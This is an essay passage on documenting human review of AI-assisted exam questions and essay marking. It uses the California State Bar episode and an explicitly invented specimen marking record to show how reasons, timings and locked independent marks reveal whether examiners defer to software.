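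The reliability figure is weak evidence about the 23 questions because they made up only 13 per cent of the total, and the other 148 could have kept the figure high even if the 23 were poor. A reliable test can also contain legally incorrect questions. A better defence would have been a file on each question, with the prompt and model that produced the first draft, the changes each reviewer made, the reviewer's legal qualifications and the share of strong and weak candidates who chose each answer. The 2014 *Standards* already called for developers to document how they write and review questions, so the State Bar had reason to keep such files even without a new rule on AI.

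The problem was worse because the consultants, ACS Ventures, had both drafted questions and advised the State Bar on how well the exam's questions performed. The firm may have judged its own work fairly, but critics couldn't verify that. Role assignments are meant to prevent this conflict. If the State Bar had listed who would write, review and evaluate each question, someone would probably have noticed that the firm was listed as both writer and evaluator.

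The court asked the State Bar to explain how and why it had used AI, what it had done before and after the exam to make sure the questions were reliable, and whether it had dropped any of them from the scoring. The answers are supposed to be in an AI policy, a review record and an incident report, but the court had to ask for them after the exam. The court then approved a lower passing score and ordered a return to the national multiple-choice questions in July. In the first results, about 56 per cent of candidates passed, compared with 34 per cent the previous February. The State Bar's executive director announced that she would leave, and the State Bar sued the company that had delivered the exam.

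The crashes caused most of these consequences, and it is impossible to tell what would have happened if the AI-assisted questions had been the only problem. But the late disclosure also did damage. Candidates who had narrowly failed could already blame the software that froze, and now they had reason to doubt the questions too. Duolingo would have avoided the late disclosure, because it tells candidates on its website that AI writes questions. If someone in charge at the State Bar had known enough to publish a two-sentence notice before February, it might have prevented much of the anger.

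### A specimen record for one essay

The exam board, essay and two examiners in the table below are invented. The essay is worth 30 marks, and a grade B starts at 18. The middle column is the record of an examiner who reviewed the essay properly, and the right-hand column is what the board might have if an examiner had only approved the software's mark.

| Entry | Real review | Signature |
|---|---|---|
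| Software | Marking engine 4.2, in use since 3 June | "AI marking tool" |
| Essay opened | 10:35, ninth of 40 that day | 15:42, 143rd of 200 that day |
| Examiner's own mark | 19, locked at 10:42 before she could see the software's mark | None |
| Software's mark | 15, shown at 10:42 | 15, shown as the essay opened |
| Examiner's final mark | 18, entered at 10:46 | 15, entered 19 seconds later |
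| Reason | "I had credited the railway example twice, so I took off one mark. Paragraph 4 does explain why wages fell, which the software's comments missed." | "Agree with AI" |
| Second reader | 18, without seeing the other marks, because the essay was on a grade boundary | None |
| Accountable officer | The head of assessment, by name, with authority to withhold results | "The assessment team" |
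| Appeal route | The school can ask by 24 September for a new examiner, who will see none of these marks and will give reasons | "See our website" |

The pupil gets a B in one case and a C in the other. With either record, the board could claim that a qualified examiner had confirmed every mark.

The most informative entry is the examiner's own mark, because the system locked it before showing her the software's. She could not have copied it or invented it afterwards. If she and the software had both given 15, the record would contain no changes but would still be good evidence that she had judged the essay. A board that shows examiners the software's mark first loses this evidence. It should record that order, because a final mark is weaker evidence of an examiner's own judgement if the examiner saw the software's mark first.

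The reason is useful because somebody else can check it. Another examiner can look for the railway example and see whether the pupil used it twice. She can't check "Agree with AI" against the essay, and "good structure but lacks depth" is too vague to check because it could describe many essays. A lazy examiner could have a chatbot write a more specific comment, so the board should pick some records at random and have a senior examiner compare the reasons with the essays.

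Timings can show that a review did not happen. At 240 words a minute, a 900-word essay takes nearly four minutes to read, so nobody read it in 19 seconds. Long timings do not confirm a review, and the 11 minutes in the middle column show only that the essay was open on a screen. If examiners learn that managers check timings, some will leave essays open without reading them.

The board also needs to record the version number, the accountable officer and the appeal route, although these do not show whether someone reviewed the decision or only signed it. The version number lets the board find other affected pupils if the engine turns out to be faulty. Naming an officer, rather than "the assessment team", gives the school and the regulator a specific person to question. The appeal route matters most to the pupil, so it should appear in her results notice as well as in the file, which she may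 never see.

### What many records reveal together

A few hundred records, unlike a single one, can show whether an examiner tends to defer to the software. Each time the two marks differ, the board can calculate how far she moves from her own mark towards the software's.

Share of the gap given up = (her first mark − her final mark) ÷ (her first mark − the software's mark)

The examiner in the middle column first gave 19, then saw the software's 15 and settled on 18, so she moved (19 − 18) ÷ (19 − 15), or 25 per cent, of the way to the software's mark. If she moved 80 per cent of the way on average over 300 essays, the software would mostly determine her final marks, however carefully she had formed her own. The software might have been right, so this would not prove that she was wrong to move. To find out, the board would need a senior examiner to mark a sample of the same essays without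 seeing either mark. If the senior examiner's marks were usually closer to her first marks than to her final ones, seeing the software's marks was making her marking less accurate.

The same records can show whether the problem is one examiner or how the board organises the work. If one examiner moves her marks 80 per cent of the way towards the software's and her colleagues move theirs 20 per cent, she probably needs training. If they all move 80 per cent, training one of them will not help, and the board should reconsider when it shows examiners the software's marks.

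### The cost and the risks of keeping records

If examiners spent a minute writing a reason for each of 100,000 essays, the board would pay for almost 1,700 extra hours. The board can reduce this time by having the marking system automatically record the version, the times and the order of the marks, and by asking examiners for reasons only where they matter most, such as for essays near a grade boundary or those where the examiner's and the software's marks differ widely. If one essay in ten met these conditions, writing the reasons would take about 170 hours.

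The board also has to decide how long to keep its records. A pupil will usually appeal within weeks, but the students accused in the TOEIC cases needed recordings, with their original dates and locations, several years after their tests. An organisation whose results can affect someone's visa or licence should expect disputes to last at least that long. Detailed records about candidates and examiners also put their privacy at risk, so a board might keep the full file until the appeal period ends, and then only what it would need to rerun the marking and identify who approved the mark.

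A more serious danger is that a detailed record makes it easier to blame the examiner for a failure of the wider system, since a board under pressure could publish the 19-second figure and dismiss her. The record should therefore include her workload, which the board sets. An investigator who sees that the essay was the 143rd of 200 that day will also want to question the manager who assigned them.
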